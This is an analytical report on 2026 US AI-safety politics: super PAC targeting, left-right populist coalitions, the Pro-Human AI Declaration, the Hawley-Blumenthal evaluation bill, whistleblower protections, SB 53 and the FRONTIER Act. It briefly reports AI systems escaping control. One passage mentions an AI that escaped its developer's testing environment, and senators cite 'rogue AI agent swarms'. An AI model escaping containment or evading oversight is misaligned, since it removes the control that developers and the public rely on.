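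The three targets were Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, both Republicans, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist. All three had support from Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, which had raised more than $140 million. Since the advertisements and the letter became public together, Guardrails probably chose its targets for their backers and not for their answers. (All three lost in November, but two of them were Republicans in a wave year for Democrats.)

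Few members of Congress have voted on a frontier AI bill, but a candidate's backers are easy to look up. Backers are only a rough guide to a candidate's views, because a super PAC is barred from coordinating with the candidates it helps. Candidates can therefore receive its support without asking for it, and they can denounce the advertisements but cannot refuse the help. A letter of demands is fairer in this respect, because candidates control their own answers.

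Pressure on donors may have achieved more than pressure on candidates. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after tech workers objected. The donation was five times Guardrails Alliance's starting budget.

### Joining forces over data centers

Many voters have seen a data center go up nearby or worried about their electricity bill. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) quotes Alyssa Cass, a Democratic consultant, making a version of the corporate-power argument that draws on these experiences. She described "AI oligarchs" who want to colonize children's brains, raise electric bills and eliminate jobs, but did not list extinction among the threats.

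An alliance with opponents of data centers gives safety advocates access to people who are already organized, attend public meetings and blame the same companies. It is also bipartisan. Gage describes a "horseshoe" in which left-wing and MAGA populists oppose the Tech Right, and notes that voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

The alliance could reduce extinction risk directly if it left developers with too little computing power to train larger models. Local victories are unlikely to do that, because a company that loses in one county can build in another or abroad. The complaint about electricity bills also has a much less restrictive remedy than a construction ban. Legislators can make data centers pay for their own power and equipment, which is the subject of the House vote scheduled in September. Paying in full would resolve the neighbors'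 complaint without limiting the models a company could train.

Advocates who join this fight therefore need a second request, such as independent audits, and allies who will still support that request after the first is granted. They also have to accept conflict with the construction unions.

### Three risks for the campaign

Republicans may come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, which is close to what some of the campaign's supporters want. Gage writes that the left-wing populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. That September, in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, the climate activist McKibben (2026) urged the party to take up the issue.

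Democrats seem to be responding to voters' worries about technology. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports on a study of 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled over the first nine and a half months of 2026, and mentions in their press releases nearly tripled. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, commissioned the study, but counts of posts are harder to slant than poll questions. Republicans were divided, since their voters were worried but the president had embraced the industry.

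One sympathizer with the corporate-power argument is nonetheless alarmed by the contest over AI, comparing it in *The current AI strategic landscape* to climate change, with experts and the public on one side and companies and governments on the other. This sympathizer expects progress to be slow at best and doubts there is time for that. A commenter at Transformer argued that "a purely lefty movement" will not move a right-wing administration.

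The usual reply is that the anger exists whether or not safety advocates use it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* makes this argument and asks mainstream reformers to work with grassroots activists despite their differences. Republicans could also compete for the issue. Winsor warns that Republicans such as Josh Hawley could outflank the Democrats on it, and Guardrails has shown it will attack a Democrat. Such competition would help most if Hawley's colleagues thought they could win the issue back, but they have less reason to try if every advertisement on it supports electing a Democrat.

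Technical experts could lose access to companies that campaigns attack. The safety movement has mostly worked behind the scenes, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game". Outside researchers often depend on a developer's goodwill to examine a model before release, and a company under attack has less reason to give them access. Employees who agree with the critics may also keep quiet if the critics treat everyone at the company as an enemy.

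Guardrails tries to avoid this by separating workers from their employers and taking donations from people who work in the AI industry. Brockman's change of mind suggests that employees can also have influence as open critics. Mandatory audits would be a more lasting solution, since an auditor with a legal right of access would not need an invitation, but Congress has not yet required them.

Relying on an elite insider strategy also has drawbacks. Written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that experts raised the alarm before they built a coalition that could turn fear and anger into politics. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues against trying to create a mass constituency, but acknowledges that people want one because the elite strategy seems to be losing to industry lobbying.

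This argument may also lead legislators to remedies other than the ones AI safety campaigns want. Data centers and school phone bans dominated the Democrats' messages in the Reset Tech study, and House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies. Neither a phone ban nor a refused bailout would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Antitrust action could make the race between developers worse, because breaking up a leading developer might leave two companies racing instead of one. Antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

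Campaigns over AI safety bills can neglect the subject of safety. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how advocates reacted to a federal draft from Representative Lori Trahan that combined frontier safety rules with preemption of many state laws. ARI ran advertisements against her that, by Leicht's account, linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings and did not mention what the draft would do for safety. ARI had a serious reason to oppose the draft, because the state laws were strong and might have produced a better bargain later. But voters who saw only those advertisements would not have learned that the draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

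Defenders of the broader campaign can answer that narrow safety arguments have not produced a federal law either, and that politicians who owe the industry nothing will be easier to persuade later. The second claim is plausible, especially for Democrats elected with help from Guardrails, but it depends on someone asking them for frontier AI rules after the election.

### Anthropic as ally or opponent

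The dispute over working with AI companies is mostly about Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to safety advocates. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. A campaign that makes all AI-industry money a political liability would hurt those candidates too.

The adviser accepts this in the essay, dismissing the contrast between a "good" Anthropic and a "bad" OpenAI as probably branding and calling a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast". Guardrails was more selective in its October advertisements. All three targets had support from the rival network, which was the group trying hardest to limit regulation.

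Critics who reject Anthropic's money suspect that it makes the groups that accept it more cautious. The evidence is mixed. Reports that disagreements with Anthropic held up the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill support their suspicion. But ARI, which Leicht describes as connected to the Public First network, rejected Trahan's offer of preemption, a concession the industry had long wanted.

Anthropic also has critics who think it wants too much regulation. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens people to obtain rules that favor it, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the present effects of AI, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the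 company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm its products can do now.

These critics came together on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges, and concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, also organized the 2023 statement on extinction that Anthropic's chief executive signed.

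The names came from camps that rarely cooperate:

- **Safety campaigners**, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, and the leaders of PauseAI.
- **Accelerationists and supporters of open models**, among them Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI, and Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face.
- **Left-leaning organizers and authors' advocates**, such as McKibben and Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild.
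- **Figures from the right**, including Joe Allen, a critic of AI known from Steve Bannon's *War Room*, and Tim Estes, who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future.
- **Academics**, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

There were more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that they "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

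The statement was worded so that people with those disagreements could all sign it. It says that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can take to mean rules that burden smaller competitors, much as Sacks did. The same words also fit the center's accusation that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. The two sides would vote differently on almost any bill, but the statement does not propose one. Some signers also run technology companies and might gain if Anthropic lost its reputation.

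In the days after the offering, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the wider criticism from former allies (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The spokesperson said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top" in which it built AI carefully, succeeded commercially and led other companies to compete on safety. Anthropic had also claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" after Coxon resigned in September, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

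Anthropic could have better safeguards than a competitor, which would be a benefit, and still speed up the AI race by taking part in it. The charge that it does so became harder to dismiss in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Legislators can still use Anthropic's support to show that a rule is workable, but it would be unwise to let the company's objections limit what the rule requires.

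### The version on the right

Many conservatives learned to distrust technology companies when social media platforms removed posts and suspended accounts. Like the left, they speak of oligarchs, but they also worry that AI companies will decide what people may say and come between parents and their children. Estes's alliance and Hawley's chatbot bill both draw on the fear about parents and children.

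The left and right therefore propose different remedies. Sanders wants a new federal department that would approve AI systems, and some Democrats would tax AI companies to pay for a stronger safety net. Conservatives have more often tried to keep children away from particular products, give families and state attorneys general a way to sue, or let states write their own rules. Mills and Curi name Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as one of the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation. The populist right may see the safety net itself as part of the harm. The reader who commented at Transformer thought they would be horrified by mass unemployment in which people live permanently on a basic income and cannot improve their lives through hard work.

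Arguments about censorship are the hardest part of this version to combine with AI safety. Developers reduce the danger of weapons partly by training models to refuse certain requests, and opponents can describe any required refusal as a limit on speech. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile right-wing article, calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle", although Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed the group's founding document.

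In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, Karpf objects to using one label for both movements. He recalls that researchers once grouped Trump and Sanders together as populists, which he thinks hid more important differences between them. His warning applies especially to remedies, though Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal on evaluating advanced AI systems is an exception.

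## Bringing progressives and the populist right into one coalition

Progressives and the populist right distrust the same AI companies but rarely want the same law. A campaign that needs votes from both has to get them to act together before they settle their differences. Most campaigns combine several of the five tactics below, listed roughly from the smallest commitment to the largest.

| Tactic | What it asks of participants | What it hides |
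|---|---|---|
| Short statement | A signature under general principles | Which law would put the principles into effect, and what a signer would give up to get it |
| Separate messengers | Each person speaks to their own side in its own terms | Each audience may expect a different law |
| Shared event | A speech, and some embarrassment at appearing beside an opponent | Contradictions between speakers, since nobody has to answer anyone else |
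| Sign-on letter | Support for specific demands, addressed to specific lawmakers | How hard each signer will work, and who declined to sign |
| Paired sponsors | A Democrat and a Republican agree on the text of a bill | How few colleagues either of them may bring along |

Using separate messengers can be honest. A pastor and a union leader can ask for the same audit for different reasons, and each will probably get a better hearing from their own side. Some super PAC networks apply the same idea by running a separate arm for each party. The coalition runs into trouble when those reasons lead its members to want different laws.

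### The appeals to conservatives

More Republican officials have backed the states' rights appeal than any other. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called the proposed moratorium a violation of state rights during the 2025 fight over it. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported President Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but could not give up their power to protect their citizens. This wording let them oppose the measure without opposing the president. When Trump returned to the idea of a moratorium that November, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida compared it to mask mandates during the pandemic, the Daily Herald reported.

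The weakness of this appeal is that it also supports a state's right to regulate AI lightly or not at all. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state with guardrails for children. A conservative who agrees with her may also object to a strong federal regulator.

The appeal to family goes beyond chatbots. Its main proponent is the Institute for Family Studies. The institute's Michael Toscano accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Transhumanists want to use technology to alter or surpass human nature. Toscano's complaint covers fathers who lose their jobs as well as children who confide in machines, so it gives social conservatives a reason to work with unions.

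Religious messengers include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders. Church members trust their churches and meet every week, but many religious communities feel unprepared to deal with AI, according to *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account of a meeting of religious and secular groups. Faith also doesn't always make people cautious about the pace of AI development. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

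The argument from human dignity comes closest to the extinction argument. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, describes an evangelical belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room* told Woolf he considers the AI industry's project "among the most blasphemous endeavors". People who believe this have a reason to oppose superintelligence even if engineers could prove it safe. Many safety researchers would drop their objection if they had that proof, so the two groups could support the same ban and later disagree about when to lift it.

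### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute combined these appeals with progressive ones in a single document. In late January 2026, it gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, according to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The participants listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) came from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, *War Room* and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

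The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future, told Nguyen that corporate interests usually dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The participants agreed quickly, and 94 percent approved even the least popular position. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests and drafted the preamble, and nobody had to vote on a budget or a bill.

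The result, published on March 4, has 33 principles, with something for each faction:

- **AI safety groups** got a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They also got off-switches and independent review before development of highly autonomous systems.
- **Progressives** got principles against monopolies and bailouts, and one in favor of sharing AI's economic benefits broadly.
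- **Conservatives** got protection for family, faith communities, free speech and religious practice, and a refusal to make AI systems legal persons.

By late 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 313 organizations and 908 individuals as signers, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. But a signature could indicate only loose support, since the New Orleans draft asked signers only to agree with "the spirit of" the principles. The published text dropped that phrase, but the AFL-CIO Tech Institute used it again in a separate statement, which added eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. Nguyen's article carries a correction because the Future of Life Institute had at first listed the AFL-CIO itself as a signer.

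The principles don't mention China or preemption, and they don't specify which agency would enforce them. Leaving those questions out probably made the document easier to sign. Even so, Randi Weingarten, who helped draft it, told Nguyen that her teachers' union can exert only so much pressure alone, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined in.

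### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The declaration's supporters met in Washington on September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The program for the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" included Coxon, Weingarten, Megan Garcia, Senator Marsha Blackburn and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

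At a D.C. summit, Bernie Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Steve Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they recommended opposite policies toward China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and American technology, before turning to domestic regulation. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described this disagreement as a limit of the new alliance.

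A government would find it hard to do both. A president could cut off chips first and offer to restore them in exchange for a pause. But that would be a bargain with Beijing, and Bannon was asking for what sounded like a permanent break.

A Republican who worries about losing the AI race with China would also find Bannon's plan easier to accept than Sanders's, which requires trusting Beijing. The easiest bill for both men to support would test or restrain American companies and leave China out, but it would not address that Republican's worry.

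Speakers disagreed about domestic policy too. Janssen (2026) writes in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that the short speeches by House members showed how divided Congress was. Greg Casar drew loud applause for proposing to ban systems too powerful for people to control. Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", which probably made joining less appealing to any Republican officeholder who was considering it.

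### The letter of September 16

The next day 20 organizations sent Senate leaders a much more specific letter. ARI (2026) and the other signers wrote that the most advanced systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The word "plausibly" probably helped, since it lets a consumer group sign without predicting extinction. The letter's three minimum demands were binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to add rules. It also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

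The letter does not specify which agency should write the standards, which models they should cover, or what penalties should follow, and it does not mention China. It is still far more detailed than the declaration, and its signers are much less balanced. Some of these groups call themselves nonpartisan, so the following classification is approximate.

| Leaning | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Conservative (1) | Institute for Family Studies |
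| AI safety groups that work with both parties (8) | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Progressive or left-leaning (7) | Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Consumer, youth and good-government groups without a clear side (4) | Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Design It For Us, Issue One |

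Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who sponsored the RAISE Act, is the only politician among the five individual signers. Bannon had spoken at the assembly the day before, but neither he nor *War Room* signed, and no church or union did either. The organizers may not have had time to ask them, so their absence does not prove that they refused. But the list does include a conservative group that a Republican senator's aide would recognize.

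The Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media also signed a letter that leaves their main concern, children's chatbots, out of its minimum demands and mentions it only as a subject that deserves Congress's attention. Their support for someone else's priority is better evidence of a working alliance than anything at the assembly.

### Hawley and Blumenthal

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had agreed on actual legislation a year earlier. The bill they urged leaders to bring to a vote in September 2026 was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It has these main provisions:

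- **Scope.** It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The energy secretary can propose a different definition, but Congress has to approve it.
- **Testing.** Within 90 days the Energy Department must set up a program that offers classified tests for loss of control, deceptive behavior, use by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. It must also look at harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets.
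- **Duties.** Developers must take part and hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the department asks.
- **Penalties.** A developer that does not comply may not release its model, and pays at least $1 million for each day of a violation.
- **Next steps.** Within 360 days the department must recommend a permanent system of oversight. It must also propose ways to deal with superintelligence, which may include nationalization.
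- **Expiry.** The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Under the bill, a company that takes part in testing and hands over its materials can release a model even if it did badly in every test. Reason (2025), the libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would submit their models for "testing and approval", but the bill doesn't require approval. The two senators could probably agree because they only had to settle how to find out about the danger, and left a later Congress to decide what to forbid.

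Hawley and Blumenthal also presented the bill in terms that suited their parties. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, a 2025 release from Sen. Hawley's office, quotes Hawley on national security and Big Tech and Blumenthal on unsafe products and infrastructure. Both mention labor and civil liberties, but neither mentions superintelligence or existential threats, though the bill names both. An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, still called the bill "an exciting step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

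The Senate sent the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action by June 2026. The senators argued in their September letter, which Solender quotes, that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. Blumenthal asked for support again at a hearing on September 30. There is no sign of a vote since, and the bill will lapse in January.

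Its ideas may last longer. In 2026, Sen. Blackburn's office published a draft that includes the same kind of evaluation program in one title and Hawley's chatbot bill in an adjacent one. Maria Cantwell, Cruz's likely successor, also favors testing by the national laboratories, most of which belong to the Energy Department.

### Agreeing on what to stop

These coalitions have been better at blocking legislation than at passing it. Everyone who opposed the moratorium could vote to remove it, whether they wanted strict state laws, weak ones or none. To pass a new law, they have to agree on how strict it should be. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

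People who agree that AI needs an off-switch can still disagree about who should control it. The declaration says that human operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's Kill Switch Act would put that into law. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for his own version, in which companies, not the government, would control the switch. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms. Who controls the switch matters a great deal if the company itself is ignoring the danger.

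Campaigns can reduce this problem by agreeing on a second request before they win the first. The September 16 letter did this by asking for standards and audits as well as defending state laws. Its coalition then had trouble keeping conservatives, or never had many.

### Loyalty to the president

Trump makes it harder for Republicans who share progressives' complaints about AI to vote for legislation. On September 14, the day before the assembly, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Solender. Two weeks later he met AI executives, who signed a safety commitment that he described as "morally binding". The commitment gave Republicans a reason to call legislation unnecessary.

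Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley used his subcommittee's September 30 hearing to promote a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design, but most of his Republican colleagues stayed closer to the president. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked about competing with China, although Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting. Around the same time, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

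Breaking with Trump on AI has so far hurt Republicans less than one might expect. Hawley opposed the president on state laws and kept his subcommittee, and he does not face Missouri voters again until 2030. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes him as a possible presidential candidate who thinks children's safety, jobs and electricity bills can turn his party against Big Tech. The consequence for him has mainly been that his bills don't reach the floor. DeSantis had a similar experience in Florida, where his AI Bill of Rights passed the state senate but the House speaker refused to hold a vote, according to Spitfire News.

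Defying Trump in general is much riskier. In May 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy and Representative Thomas Massie both lost Republican primaries, as Axios' *Trump's revenge spree stuns Senate Republicans* (2026) recounts. Greene left Congress in January after breaking with him. These disputes were mainly about issues other than AI, but a Republican deciding whether to co-sponsor an AI bill has reason to consider what happened to all three. Moran has Trump's endorsement and still sponsors AI safety bills, which suggests that a member who avoids a public fight with Trump can support some AI safety legislation without losing his backing.

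### Attacks on money and origins

Opponents can also break up a coalition by asking who paid for it. Humans First began as a cross-party group. At its March 2026 meeting in a New York church, Joe Allen represented the MAGA side, and one organizer was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the left-wing Sunrise Movement. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks attacked the group on X as "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

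A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer. By dropping its left wing, the group gave up its claim to speak for both sides, but conservative outlets kept attacking it as a front for the left. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced its origins to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has financed much of the work on AI safety and that many on the right associate with Democratic donors.

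The Future of Life Institute is less exposed to that charge because it advertises its mixture of allies. But any Republican who signs its statements appears on the same public list as Susan Rice and the Progressive Democrats of America. A conservative group can avoid both the charge and the public association by raising its own money and writing its own letter in support of the same clause, though its allies then have less control over what else it asks for.

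## Transparency and whistleblower bills as narrower proposals

Coalitions divided over what to forbid can often agree that AI companies should disclose more. A transparency bill requires developers to publish safety plans or report incidents without setting a safety standard, and a whistleblower bill protects workers who report a danger. Advocates turned to such bills after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024.

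### Why disclosure is easier to vote for

Mandatory disclosure adds little work for the largest developers because they already do much of it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote on the state's transparency bill, includes a letter of support from Anthropic. The company wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many competitors already followed. It also wanted a law because it feared that rivals might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to get ahead. The analysis estimated that handling incident reports and risk summaries would cost the state only in the low millions of dollars a year.

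Legislators who fear that AI could cause extinction and those who find that fear absurd can also both vote for disclosure. SB 53 makes a developer publish a plan explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but does not prescribe a method or specify how much risk is too much. A large developer that breaks its plan can be fined, but since the company writes the plan, its lawyers have a reason to promise less.

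Groups with different goals can support disclosure for their own reasons. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the bill's supporters the AI Futures Project, the state federation of labor unions, a council of iron workers, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and AI for Animals. Each could find something useful in a company's safety plan, even though they would struggle to write a safety standard together.

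The votes on SB 53 suggest that whistleblower protections are even easier to pass. In May 2025, when the bill combined these protections with a plan for a public computing cluster, the state senate passed it 37 to 0. Every Republican voted for it, and the three senators who did not vote were Democrats. The Assembly then added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. When the bill returned to the senate in September, eight senators voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Industry groups were lobbying against it by then, so the new requirements may have lost the bill votes partly by attracting organized opposition.

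### Three bills compared

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, as part of SB 53 does in California. New York's RAISE Act mainly concerns what companies disclose.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of similar models, with the main duties on the largest | Workers at AI companies, including contractors |
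| What they must publish or report | A safety plan, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Similar documents, serious incidents within 72 hours, and details of the company's ownership | Nothing. The bill protects people who choose to report |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation | A worker who suffers retaliation can seek reinstatement, back pay and damages |
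| Sponsors | Two Democrats | Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Three senators from each party, led by Republican Chuck Grassley; in the House, Jay Obernolte (R) and Ted Lieu (D) |
| Supporters | Encode, Anthropic, unions, Common Sense Media | AI safety groups, including Encode | Whistleblower advocates and AI safety groups |
| Opponents | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups | Leading the Future, the industry super PAC | Business groups opposed similar protections in California |
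| Votes | Senate 37–0 on the early version; Assembly 59–7 and Senate 29–8 on the final one | Passed both chambers in June 2025 | No floor vote |
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Introduced May 2025, not enacted |

The details of New York's reporting deadline and penalties come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft.

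Amendments narrowed California's bill before those final votes. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send the state a confidential summary instead.

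The chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless it was changed further. They complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing China's DeepSeek. That is a fair criticism of a revenue threshold, although the law would have been more burdensome if it had covered small companies too. In these complaints, the groups did not dispute that large developers should disclose their safety practices.

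### What happens when an employee reports a danger

Suppose a safety tester at a large California developer finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. Her manager intends to release it anyway. SB 53 would work as follows:

1. **The company tells her about her rights.** Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must post notices at work and send a written notice every year, which employees acknowledge.
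2. **She checks that the law covers her.** It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester qualifies, but a salesperson who sees the same results probably does not. Contractors lost their protection in the September amendments.
3. **She decides whether her evidence is strong enough.** She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the transparency law. She does not have to prove either.
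4. **She chooses where to report.** She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. She can also use an anonymous channel that large developers must provide, for which CalMatters describes the test as a good-faith belief.
5. **The company responds.** If she uses the internal channel, it must update her every month on its investigation. Each quarter, it must give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses.
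6. **She can sue if the company punishes her.** If she wins, the court can also award her attorney's fees.
7. **The public may learn something later.** The attorney general publishes an annual summary of whistleblower reports with identifying details removed.

None of these steps stops the model's release. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company has broken its published safety plan or misled the public. But if the plan permits the release, the tester may have reported a serious danger without identifying any violation. The quarterly summary could then matter more than the fine, because directors who have read a warning can't easily claim ignorance after a disaster.

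The law also leaves journalists and the public off its list of recipients for protected disclosures, so it would not cover a current employee who posted a warning on X, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the posted notices but criticizes the protections overall.

Business groups, by contrast, argued that existing law was enough. They noted that most whistleblower protections apply to illegal acts, which gives employees a clear standard, whereas researchers may disagree about what is dangerous. But an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, and a rule limited to illegal acts would not cover that case, the one that worries safety advocates most.

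### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan brought much of the state approach into their Great American AI Act draft in June 2026 and added regular checks by licensed outside organizations. The draft would also bar states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development, which provoked a campaign against it. Some safety advocates thought the federal rules were too weak, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

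On July 23 they introduced the frontier-risk part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It went further than SB 53 by applying stricter rules to larger companies. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes three levels:

- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
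- **Large developers** would also publish a safety plan, and an outside auditor would check that they followed it. A company counts as large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organization to judge every six months whether their safety practices were adequate.

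The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The licensed organizations let the sponsors avoid writing technical standards into law, but each developer would choose the one that reviews it. King expects competition for a good reputation to encourage rigorous work, and the department could revoke a license for bias or shoddy work. He also says that no developer wants a slow or expensive reviewer. A developer could therefore prefer a lenient one, so the rigor of reviews would depend heavily on the department's willingness to revoke licenses.

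King would also change the thresholds. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still escape the strictest checks, because those checks apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests. The government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

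The FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, evenly divided by party, gave different reasons for supporting it in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared startups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid fifty sets of state rules. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step".

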